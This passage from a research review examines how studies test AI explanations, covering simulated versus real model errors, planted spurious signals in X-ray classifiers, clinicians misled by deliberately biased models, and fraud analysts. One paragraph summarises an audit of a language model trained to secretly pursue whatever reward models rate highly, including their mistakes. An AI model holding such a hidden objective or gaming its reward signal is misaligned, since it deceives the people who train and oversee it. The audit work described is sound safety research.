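Fok and Weld's argument could account for the lack of improvement, since a short passage is easy to check even without an explanation. But people still accepted almost half the wrong answers. Some may not have checked, and others may have found what looked like support. Anyone who searched the Genghis Khan passage for "posthumously" would have found the word beside BERT's wrong answer. In the maze experiments, by contrast, checking a wrong answer could only count against it. With real errors, the evidence that led the model to a wrong answer can also mislead the person checking it.

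### Reasons that a language model writes for itself

Newer models can write a reason for each answer. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested such reasons on a task from education. Participants read a tutor's praise for a student and judged whether it was effective, meaning that it was specific and recognised effort rather than talent. An early version of GPT-4 labelled the same responses, wrote a reason for each label and highlighted the relevant words. Three experienced educators had decided the correct labels beforehand.

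The 95 participants included 47 trained tutors. Each participant went through five rounds of 20 responses, with a different kind of help each round. The researchers chose which of GPT-4's output people saw, but didn't report editing any of it. GPT-4 had been right on 88% of the collected responses, and they selected items so that it was right on 80% of those shown, with four errors per round. They also made sure its first five suggestions were right so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in it.

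The mix of errors is less clear. The paper describes each round as containing three false negatives, where GPT-4 rejected effective praise, and one false positive. But its accuracy figures for GPT-4 imply about 7 false negatives and 18 false positives in total, nearly the reverse ratio. Four rounds would need 12 false negatives, so either participants saw some errors twice or the description has the two terms reversed.

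The table gives the share of wrong decisions, separately for the responses that GPT-4 got wrong and those it got right.

| Help shown | Tutors, GPT-4 wrong | Others, GPT-4 wrong | Tutors, GPT-4 right | Others, GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Label | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Label and highlights | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| Label and written reason | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
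| All three | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

Written reasons significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Highlights had no significant effect on either. When tutors saw a reason as well as the label, they made about 0.4 more mistakes per round on the four responses GPT-4 got wrong, and about 0.8 fewer on the 16 it got right. Their accuracy rose from 70% to 73%, but across all participants the reasons had no significant effect on accuracy. People took 10 to 13 seconds per response with explanations, compared with 6 or 7 without. Neither tutors nor other participants matched GPT-4's accuracy of 80%.

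The first row shows how people did without any help. They were wrong about half the time on the responses that GPT-4 got wrong, and less than a quarter of the time on the others. GPT-4's mistakes were mostly on responses that people also found difficult, so people had little knowledge of their own for questioning its reasons.

The rise in overreliance matches the result of the 2025 experiment on reliance on language models. Chen and colleagues used an older model, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes on this task. But its remaining mistakes might not be easier to catch, since they could come with better-written explanations.

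A more recent study, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), used a model's errors without selecting among them, but it had no human participants. A forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use for 60 weeks, with errors ranging from 0.3% to 80.2%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned a SHAP analysis of each forecast into a short text, and the same two models then acted as readers. One of their tasks was to choose the range that a forecast's error fell in. They chose correctly 42% of the time when they had the SHAP values and the forecasting model's track record, and 39% when they also had the written explanation.

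Lukassen and colleagues tested written explanations of a forecasting model using language models in place of readers with no technical background. The explanations didn't improve the simulated readers' accuracy on any of five tasks, though they raised stated confidence. A control text without useful content also raised confidence, which suggests that having something to read was enough. When the researchers fed the forecasting model abnormal data, the explanations seemed to make the simulated readers less likely to flag its predictions as unreliable. An experiment with people who have no technical background would be needed to find out whether they respond the same way.

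### Compared with simulated errors

Explanations generally look less useful in these studies than the highlighted route did in large mazes. With real errors, explanations increased overreliance on the model in tasks involving LSAT questions, beer reviews and tutors' praise, and had no detectable effect when people predicted income or reoffending. These results alone may not show that simulated errors make explanations look better than they are.

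But results vary just as much within each kind of study. In the mazes, showing the route as a line helped people, but listing its steps did not. Among the studies of real errors, Wikipedia sentences helped people decide which answers to accept, and highlights helped them when the model misjudged a book review. In both kinds of study, the explanations that helped either gave people something they could check or accompanied mistakes they could recognise on their own. How easy an error is to check may therefore matter more than whether the model or the researchers made it. The two are connected, though, because researchers can write an explanation that exposes the error.

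None of these studies can distinguish between the two possibilities, because none compared a model's errors with invented ones on the same task. Chen and colleagues' participants saw the same 20% error rate as those in the maze experiments, but their task was a matter of judgment, the explanation was a paragraph of prose, and the errors were mostly on cases that people also found hard. Any of these differences could explain the opposite effects on overreliance. The studies also used different models, from a classifier that uses a few facts about a defendant to GPT-4, and these models can give different kinds of explanations.

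The studies also differed in how closely their real errors matched those people would meet in use. Only Alufaisan and colleagues drew a fresh random sample for every participant. The other teams with human participants showed genuine model answers but fixed the error rate or filtered the cases, and in the BERT study some of the "AI" answers came from people. To test whether the source of an error matters, researchers would have to give some participants the model's own errors and others invented ones, while keeping the task, inputs, error rate and form of explanation the same. With the defendants, for instance, they could have a script make wrong predictions for a random 31%. The model's own errors probably involve defendants with misleading records. The script would also get obvious cases wrong, and people might well catch more of those errors even if the explanations were no better.

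## Is it enough to plant a fault in a real model?

A planted fault is a compromise between scripted errors and real ones, because the model makes the mistakes itself but the researchers know what a good explanation ought to show. Researchers usually plant a spurious signal, which is something in the training data that correlates with the right answer but has no meaningful connection to it. Models also learn to rely on such signals when nobody has planted them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, mention a hip-fracture detector that had come to rely on the type of scanner. They wanted to know whether explanations would reveal a fault like that to someone who didn't already suspect it.

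### Planting the fault and checking that it took

In one of their examples, a model sorts X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a signal and a class. The researchers pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the X-rays of all the children in the pre-puberty class.
2. Train a model on the altered data in the ordinary way.
3. Check that the model relies on the tag. Take X-rays without a tag that the model puts in some other class, add the tag, and count how often the answer changes to "pre-puberty".
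4. Obtain a sound model for comparison and check that the tag doesn't sway it.
5. Run the explanation methods on both models, using X-rays with and without the tag, and compare the results.

The third step produces what Adebayo and colleagues call the spurious score. It is the probability that adding the signal to an X-ray switches the model's prediction to the class that goes with the signal, given that the model predicted a different class without it. If the model puts 200 untagged X-rays in other classes and the tag moves 180 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tested. Without this check, they might have blamed an explanation for not showing a fault the model didn't have.

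The data are semi-synthetic because the images are real and only the signals are artificial. The researchers also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a striped pattern and a blurred background in addition to the tag.

They tested three kinds of explanation. Four of the methods produce heatmaps. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, which the user has to define with example images. The last kind ranks the training images by how much each influenced a particular prediction.

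### Tags, blurs and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues first compared the explanations by computer, without participants. For heatmaps, they used a standard measure of how similar two images look. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four heatmap methods for the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
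|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's heatmap and an ideal one showing only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and sound models, on X-rays without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty and sound models, on X-rays with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row is for a simulated user who already suspects the signal and picks an X-ray that contains it. Here the heatmaps pointed to the tag reasonably well but largely missed the blur, even though the model depended on it.

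The second row imitates a user who suspects nothing and has only ordinary X-rays to look at. If the two models' heatmaps look alike, this user has no warning. The scores don't settle whether heatmaps can reveal an unknown tag, though Adebayo and colleagues conclude that they don't. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. It is less clear that a user would notice, because a user normally has one model and no sound version to compare it with, and two sound models might also give somewhat different heatmaps.

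The third row is about false alarms. When an X-ray had a tag, the sound model's heatmaps looked moderately similar to the faulty model's and partly highlighted the tag, although the sound model didn't rely on it. A user could easily reject a sound model for this reason.

Guided backpropagation, one of the heatmap methods, did best at pointing to the tag in the faulty model (0.81), so a study that included only faulty models would have ranked it first. But it was also the most prone to false alarms (0.68). Both results may arise because the method highlights conspicuous shapes regardless of how the model uses them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) had already found in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* that its heatmaps hardly change when the upper layers of a network get new random values, which destroys much of what the network has learned.

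TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it was less reliable at detecting the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than heatmaps. However, it can only detect a hospital tag if someone thinks to test for one. When the researchers compared only medical concepts, such as the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines, they couldn't detect a difference between the faulty and sound models.

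The ranking of training images could be misleading. For a tagged X-ray, more of the top-ranked training images had tags when the model was faulty, which is a useful clue for someone looking for tags. But more of them also belonged to the right class, which looks like a sign of a good model.

### What people made of the explanations

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Most had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell.

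The researchers had paired each of ten dog breeds with a background, so that in the training photographs every beagle stood in a canyon and every Chihuahua against a blue sky. They gave other models different defects, shuffling all the training labels for one and replacing the last layer of another with random values. They also ran a normal model on photographs of breeds it had not been trained to recognize.

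Participants firmly rejected the models with these other defects, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. The predictions didn't reveal the defect in the model that relied on backgrounds. They were presumably mostly right, since participants saw dogs on the same backgrounds as in training. This model's median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 with the three heatmap methods, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Most participants said the heatmap hadn't highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

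With two of the methods, people were clearly warier of the faulty model. With the third, integrated gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher on average than the normal one (3.05 against 2.81). Everyone saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how much of the wariness came from them and how much from the odd sight of a beagle in a canyon. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people may have relied on the predictions because they know dogs, and that they might act differently on a task they know nothing about.

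The 2022 study added a group that saw no explanations. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and told a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table gives median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
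| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no explanation worked for people who hadn't been warned, and that only TCAV worked for those who had. This is right if the standard is that people reject the faulty model. But among people who hadn't been warned, heatmaps and concepts lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. A 3 is the midpoint of the scale, so these people doubted the faulty model but weren't ready to reject it. The influential training images lowered the ratings of both models, which looks more like general caution.

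### A classifier in place of the user

*Explainer Divergence Scores* was a direct reply to the 2022 paper, and its subtitle says that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that similarity scores are hard to interpret and can't compare different kinds of explanation, because each kind needs its own measure. In a toy example, they scored an ideal heatmap and one made of pure noise for how well they showed a known signal. The ideal heatmap got 1.000 and the noise 0.965. (Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between pairs of random images, so this problem may depend on how the images are prepared.)

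Cardozo and colleagues replaced the user with a second model. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound classifiers on pictures of simple shapes. They took explanations from 70 of each and trained the second model to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty classifier. Then they tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 classifiers. Its accuracy is the score, so 50% means that the explanations didn't help it tell faulty classifiers from sound ones.

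The score was above 50% for every kind of explanation and every signal. On one set of shapes, the second model was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training images. On the other set, it was right at least 98% of the time with heatmaps, even for shapes that were unrelated to the planted signal and didn't contain it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person could use, though they didn't test this with people.

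The two papers are compatible because Cardozo and colleagues asked whether an explanation contains any trace of the fault, while Adebayo and colleagues asked, in their user study, whether people act on the explanation. "Unknown" also means different things in the two papers. Adebayo and colleagues' uninformed participants had to notice a problem without knowing what it would look like, but Cardozo and colleagues' second model had learned from labelled explanations of other classifiers with the same planted signal. A hospital that suspects a fault in its X-ray model can't train such a detector unless it can guess the fault, plant it in dozens of other models and collect their explanations.

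### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' studies judged a model as a whole. In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues measured how planted faults affected individual diagnoses.

The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that each reviewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They had no AI help on the first two cases, a model's predictions on the next six, and advice from a hypothetical colleague on the last. A randomly chosen 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions, and the other 231 saw only the predictions.

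Some predictions came from standard models and others from models the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heatmap on the chest X-ray, and a biased model's heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

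Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased predictions did serious harm, mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose conditions that patients didn't have. Heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost. They also added 1.5 points with the standard models, so there is little sign that they helped people recognise the bias in particular.

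Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had deliberately made the explanations obvious, with the model focusing entirely on areas unrelated to the illness, and had expected clinicians to notice. Unlike people who lack the knowledge to question a highlighted feature, clinicians know that bone density isn't a sign of pneumonia. But a heatmap only shows a location, so a clinician who sees a bright patch over the bones still has to work out what it means and why it is there before concluding that the model is relying on age. The clinicians also saw only six AI predictions, some of them from standard models, so they had little chance to see a pattern.

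The researchers acknowledge that an online survey differs from work on a ward, that the participants were younger than average, and that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better. The heatmaps may also have been of little help regardless of the fault. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

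### A hidden objective in a language model

Auditors have had more success finding a planted fault in a language model, but they had much more than an explanation to work with. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the automated scorers used in training, would rate highly, including things they rate highly by mistake. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective by using searches of the training data, probing conversations and tools that break the model's internal activity into separate features. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and didn't find the objective. The training data included documents about the scoring errors, so planting the objective had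 left written evidence of it.

### How a planted fault differs from an unplanned one

In both of Adebayo and colleagues' papers, the ground truth is good but not exact. A spurious score of 0.85 means that adding the tag did not change the prediction for 15% of the X-rays, so the model must also have been using something else. In the 2020 birds-and-dogs experiment, the researchers checked the fault by showing the model skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, and it gave the expected answer 97% of the time. This proves that the model could classify by background alone, but not that it ignored an animal when there was one. Likewise, the researchers checked the sound models in the 2022 study only for the three signals they had thought of.

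The planted signals were also unusually tidy. In the hand X-rays, every pre-puberty image had the tag and no other image did. An unplanned signal is often partial. Suppose a children's clinic uses an older scanner, which took 60% of the pre-puberty X-rays and 30% of the others. A model might rely on the scanner's slightly grainier images in some cases and on the bones in others, and there would be no single correct heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues chose signals confined to one area of the image because this made it easy to define a correct explanation. That choice also favours heatmaps, which can only show which areas of an image a model relies on. Of their signals, the blur is probably the most like a scanner's grain, and it gave the worst results.

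Planted faults aren't always easier to find, though. In the dog study, the photographs contained the same backgrounds as the training data, which hid the fault from anyone who judged the model by its predictions. People may notice an unplanned shortcut sooner, when the model starts making strange mistakes at a different hospital. The difficulty depends on how the researchers plant the fault, as it does with bugs that people insert into a model's output.

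A failure in this kind of study is therefore more informative than a success. If clinicians don't react when a heatmap highlights only irrelevant parts of a chest X-ray, they are unlikely to do better with a similar heatmap for a subtler fault. But people who notice that a model relies on a hospital tag may still miss that it relies on a scanner's grain. Even a clear success covers only one of the kinds of error a deployed model makes.

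Testing many different faults would help. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a shared collection of decoy datasets and buggy models, and warns that results from current evaluations might not transfer to real-world use. Such a collection could include partial, scattered and overlapping signals. Adding models whose shortcuts were discovered only after the models were in use would make it more convincing still, because nobody chose those faults with an explanation method in mind.

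## Are real outputs enough if the task is artificial?

Even when a model's mistakes are real, researchers usually decide what participants do with its outputs. They may set a decision task or an easier proxy task. They also decide how often the model is wrong, how much participants know about each case and what counts as a good result. Any of these choices can change how useful an explanation appears.

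### Predicting the AI or judging the food

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether an easier proxy task leads to the same conclusions as a decision task. They showed crowd workers 24 pictures of food. In the proxy task, 183 people saw each plate's actual fat content and predicted what an AI would answer when asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. In the decision task, 102 people answered the fat question themselves without seeing the true figure. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw its recommendation with an explanation.

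Participants who were given explanations saw example-based ones for half the pictures and rule-based ones for the other half. The example-based explanations showed four plates that the AI classed as similar. The rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, so that someone who knows bacon is fatty could work out the answer.

| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: ingredients | Decision task: examples | Decision task: ingredients |
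|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

Participants trusted and preferred the examples more in the proxy task, and the ingredient lists more in the decision task. The differences in average trust were small, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

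People also did equally well with both kinds of explanation in the proxy task, correctly predicting the AI's answer 64% of the time with either. In the decision task, they did about equally well with both when the AI was right (78% with examples and 81% with ingredients), but they caught more of its errors with examples. A researcher who had run only the decision task and chosen the AI people said they trusted more would have picked the ingredient lists, even though they were worse for catching errors. Oddly, people in the proxy task preferred the examples, which were the better design.

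The AI was a script that was right 75% of the time. Its errors were fixed at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23, so each participant saw three errors with each kind of explanation. The gap between 63% and 48% is about half an error per person. The errors were misrecognised foods, such as churros labelled as sweet potato fries, so an attentive person could often see what had gone wrong. Neither experiment showed participants a trained model's own mistakes. The study is therefore evidence about tasks, and it can't show how invented errors compare with real ones.

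The study is also an imperfect comparison of the two tasks. The researchers ran separate experiments and didn't assign people to the tasks at random. They paid $2 for the proxy task and $5 for the decision task, and the explanations in the decision task also stated the AI's recommendation. The proxy task displayed the true fat content, so someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored 75%, while participants averaged 64%.

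### Whether people read the explanation

Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because they require different amounts of attention. In a proxy task, people have to predict what the AI will do, so they must study the explanation. In a decision task, they can simply accept the recommendation. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding than the examples. The researchers suspect that people in the decision task avoided this effort by accepting the AI's answer, and perhaps took a demanding explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support the idea that people accept the AI's answer to avoid effort, since participants overrelied less when checking was easier or when they earned more for a right answer.

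Some invented numbers show how attention alone could reverse a ranking. Suppose a detailed written argument makes people who read it reject 30 percentage points more wrong answers, while a simple picture adds only 15 points among those who look at it. In a task that makes everyone study the explanation, the argument wins by 30 to 15. But if only 20% of people read the argument in practice and 60% look at the picture, the average gains are 6 and 9 points, and the picture wins. (This assumes that the people who bother to read would gain as much as everyone else.)

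Buçinca and colleagues came across what may be another effect of attention when they asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and nine said they trusted them more, which matches the results of the proxy task rather than those of the decision task they were doing. The researchers believe that having to talk about the explanations made participants think harder about them. That is plausible, but graduate students may also have different preferences from crowd workers. Thinking aloud may change how people use an interface, even though it is a standard method for studying that use.

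In the same sessions, errors affected trust differently depending on whether they seemed to fit a pattern. When participants understood a mistake and thought it reasonable for an AI to make, they remained fairly trusting. A mistake that didn't fit with the others reduced their trust more. One participant had concluded that the AI relied on shape and colour, and couldn't see why it failed on one dessert after recognising others. In a scripted study, researchers write the errors themselves, so they could lower people's trust simply by inventing mistakes that don't fit together.

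In the student dropout study by Spillner and colleagues, participants made the decision themselves and could read as much as they liked. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. They took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. The hidden instruction that most people missed was in the easiest case. The AI had agreed with every participant who was tested, so they had little reason to read on.

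This pattern matters most when the person and the AI make the same mistake. The AI's agreement then makes the person less likely to read the explanation, which may be their only warning. In only 0.68% of cases, people abandoned a first choice that the AI had just confirmed.

Spending longer on an explanation didn't necessarily help either. People spent longest on the text version, and those with no experience of AI found it very persuasive. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if it was right and 73% of the time if it was wrong. (These figures are descriptive, and the researchers didn't test the difference.)

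An explanation can also take attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they used a prototype for planning nurses' shifts, with 16 participants per design. Adding explanations shifted their relative attention away from the shift plan and towards the AI's advice. The researchers suggest that participants had less need to check the plan by hand. But if the advice is wrong, people may need to look at the plan to see the mistake.

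### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, avoided most of these artificial elements. They used a fraud model that an online retailer was already using. The retailer's system automatically approves purchases with a low risk score, declines those with a high one, and leaves the uncertain cases in between to human analysts. Three professional analysts reviewed real past transactions from this middle band, first with only the transaction data, then with the model's score as well, and finally with an explanation too. The explanation listed the six features that had counted most, according to LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees) or the similar TreeInterpreter.

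The analysts never saw the model's most confident mistakes, but they wouldn't have seen them at work either. The researchers did, however, raise the share of fraud to 50%.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same model, explanation methods and analysts, but brought the set-up closer to the analysts' actual work. A conference version followed in 2024. They made seven changes:

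| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Main measure | Accuracy and related rates | Money lost through wrong decisions |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Conditions | Data, score, three explanation methods | The same, plus random and irrelevant explanations |
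| Transactions per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with each method | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only about explanations | The same in every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | None | With all three analysts |

The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that a genuine customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one. Declining a genuine purchase carries a 50% risk of losing the sale and a 10% risk of losing the future purchases, so it costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the purchase's value. Approving a fraudulent one costs three times its value. The measure is then:

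Regret = (3 × value of fraud approved + 0.8 × value of genuine purchases declined) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine purchases)

If 15 of 100 purchases of $100 each are fraudulent, an analyst who approves 8 of the frauds and declines 10 genuine purchases is right 82% of the time, with a regret of (2,400 + 800) ÷ 34,000 = 9.4%. An analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time but has a regret of 13.2%. At a realistic fraud rate, the more accurate analyst can therefore cost the retailer more.

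The table gives both sets of results. "Caught" is the share of fraudulent transactions that analysts identified.

| Information shown | 2021: accuracy | 2021: caught | 2021: time | 2022: accuracy | 2022: caught | 2022: time | 2022: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 60 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 s | 8.9% |
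| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 s | 11.6% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 s | 10.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 46 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 s | 9.7% |
| Score and random features | | | | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 s | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | | | | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 s | 9.7% |

(The times aren't directly comparable, because the second study added ten minutes for every transaction that an analyst escalated.)

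Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that analysts made better decisions with explanations than with the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower. Explanations based on irrelevant details, such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp, led to about the same regret and accuracy as the real ones. Analysts said they were sure of their decision 27% to 36% of the time with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone.

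Jesus and colleagues report that explanations raised accuracy by between 5.5 and 8.7 percentage points over the score alone, but that this gain was not statistically significant. They had planned their sample sizes to detect differences of 15 points. In the conference version of their paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a significant gain to the explanations, and call their own conclusion drastically different. The results of the two studies differ less on whether explanations add anything to the score than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They differ much more on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the earlier study and raised it by almost 6 in the later one.

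The second study can't show which change made the difference, because the researchers made the changes together. A few of the changes can't have affected how analysts responded to the score, because the interviews took place afterwards, the random and irrelevant explanations came last, and the dollar measure only rates decisions that analysts have already made. The difference could still be due to the fraud rate, the option to escalate, the questions after each decision, the practice analysts had gained since the first experiment, or chance.

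Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the fraud rate mattered in two ways. It changes how much each type of transaction counts towards accuracy, and analysts who expect little fraud may do worse when half the transactions are fraudulent. If a share s of transactions is fraudulent, accuracy is s × (share of fraud caught) + (1 − s) × (share of genuine purchases approved). With data only, analysts in the first study caught 35.9% of the fraud and approved 84.3% of the genuine purchases. At a fraud rate of 15%, the same performance would give an accuracy of 77.0%, close to the 76.6% in the second study.

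Doing this for the other conditions gives between 78% and 81% with explanations, but only 72% with the score alone. "Data only" would then no longer be the most accurate condition, so the fraud rate could have changed the first study's ranking without any analyst behaving differently. The fraud rate doesn't explain why analysts did so much better with the score in the second study, at 82% accuracy.

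Restoring the real fraud rate also made the second study less precise about how much fraud analysts caught. At 15% fraud, 500 transactions contain only about 75 frauds, compared with about 100 or 150 per condition in the first study. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the real explanations. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there were too few frauds to rule out that the explanations made analysts miss more of them.

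The analysts' behaviour may not have been quite normal either. They said they had approached the transactions as they would a client's, but one found the experiment less stressful because there were fewer to review. At least some seem to have double-checked the explanations, which they might not have had time to do at work, and this may be part of why explanations slowed them down. At work, they also get regular feedback on which transactions they got wrong.

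### What the dentists couldn't see

A study can use a real model, real cases and experts, and still withhold information that the experts would normally have. In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in their own experiment. Ten dental specialists diagnosed mouth lesions from photographs using an image classifier that distinguishes cancer from ulcers and injuries. The system marked the lesion, highlighted the pixels that influenced its classification and showed how the case compared with similar training images.

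One senior clinician objected that this wasn't how they worked, because in practice they would see the patient and consider other factors: "braces? smoking? age?" The classifier uses only the image, so a patient's history could help a clinician catch its mistakes. A clinician who knows that a patient's new brace has been rubbing against the sore spot may question a diagnosis of cancer, whichever pixels are highlighted. Without that knowledge, clinicians have less reason to reject a wrong answer, so a study that leaves it out may overestimate how much they would rely on the AI at work.

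The effect of the missing history on the measured value of an explanation is less clear. A highlighted patch might be more useful to someone who can connect it to the brace, or unnecessary to someone who has already spotted the cause. Turchi and colleagues suggest that future studies show clinicians the patient's details even if the model doesn't use them.

Participants also said they would consult an AI mainly on difficult or ambiguous cases, whereas the experiment gave them one case straight after another. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues ask whether long series of decisions like this make people complacent. Turchi and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion that common study designs may favour overreliance. If so, the pace of the experiment could cause some of the overreliance that researchers have measured with real errors.

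Turchi and colleagues also compared two versions of the interface. They expected that revealing the AI's information gradually would make clinicians rely on it less, but reliance rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.14 on a measure of how far people move towards advice. The study had ten participants, too few for this result or the interviews to show how much the missing context matters. The interviews do identify that context, which testing on the photographs alone would not have revealed.

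### When a simpler task is good enough

Realistic studies are slow and expensive. Amarasinghe and colleagues needed 3,500 reviews for their seven conditions and had only the retailer's three analysts to do them. By contrast, the food prediction task took crowd workers seven minutes and cost $2 per person. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that insisting on realistic tasks could slow the field down. They want researchers to find out why artificial and realistic tasks give different results, so that cheaper tests can predict what will happen in use.

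Baer and colleagues defend the prediction task in their curve experiment as a minimal requirement. They argue that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it can't help people predict an AI's answers in a controlled setting with no other clues. On this view, researchers can use a simple task to discard weak explanations and test only the rest in more realistic tasks. Amarasinghe and colleagues doubt that being able to predict a model is necessary or sufficient for making good decisions with it.

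Which side is right probably depends on how the explanation is supposed to help. Highlighted features help mostly by showing how the model works, so they are of little use if people learn nothing about the model from them. A Wikipedia sentence that confirms an answer can help even if it doesn't teach people to predict what the model will say next, so it would be wrong to discard it because of a prediction task. Passing the prediction test is also less informative than failing it. In the food study, both kinds of explanation did equally well on predictions, but one was clearly better for catching errors.

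Sometimes a user's whole purpose is to understand the model. An engineer may need to know how a model will treat next month's data, and an inspector may need to work out which applicants a lending model will reject. For them, predicting the model's output is the decision task, or very close to it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses "simulatability" to mean how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. Simulatability studies with people are hard to scale, so it is tempting to replace the participants with language models, but language models can bypass the explanations.

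The engineer and the inspector often care most about predicting failures. In the food study, people correctly predicted the AI's answer about 72% of the time when the AI was right but only about 40% of the time when it was wrong. The overall score of 64% doesn't show that difference. The failures were also scripted, so even the 40% doesn't show how well people would anticipate a trained model's failures.

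## How should a study be designed to protect its validity?

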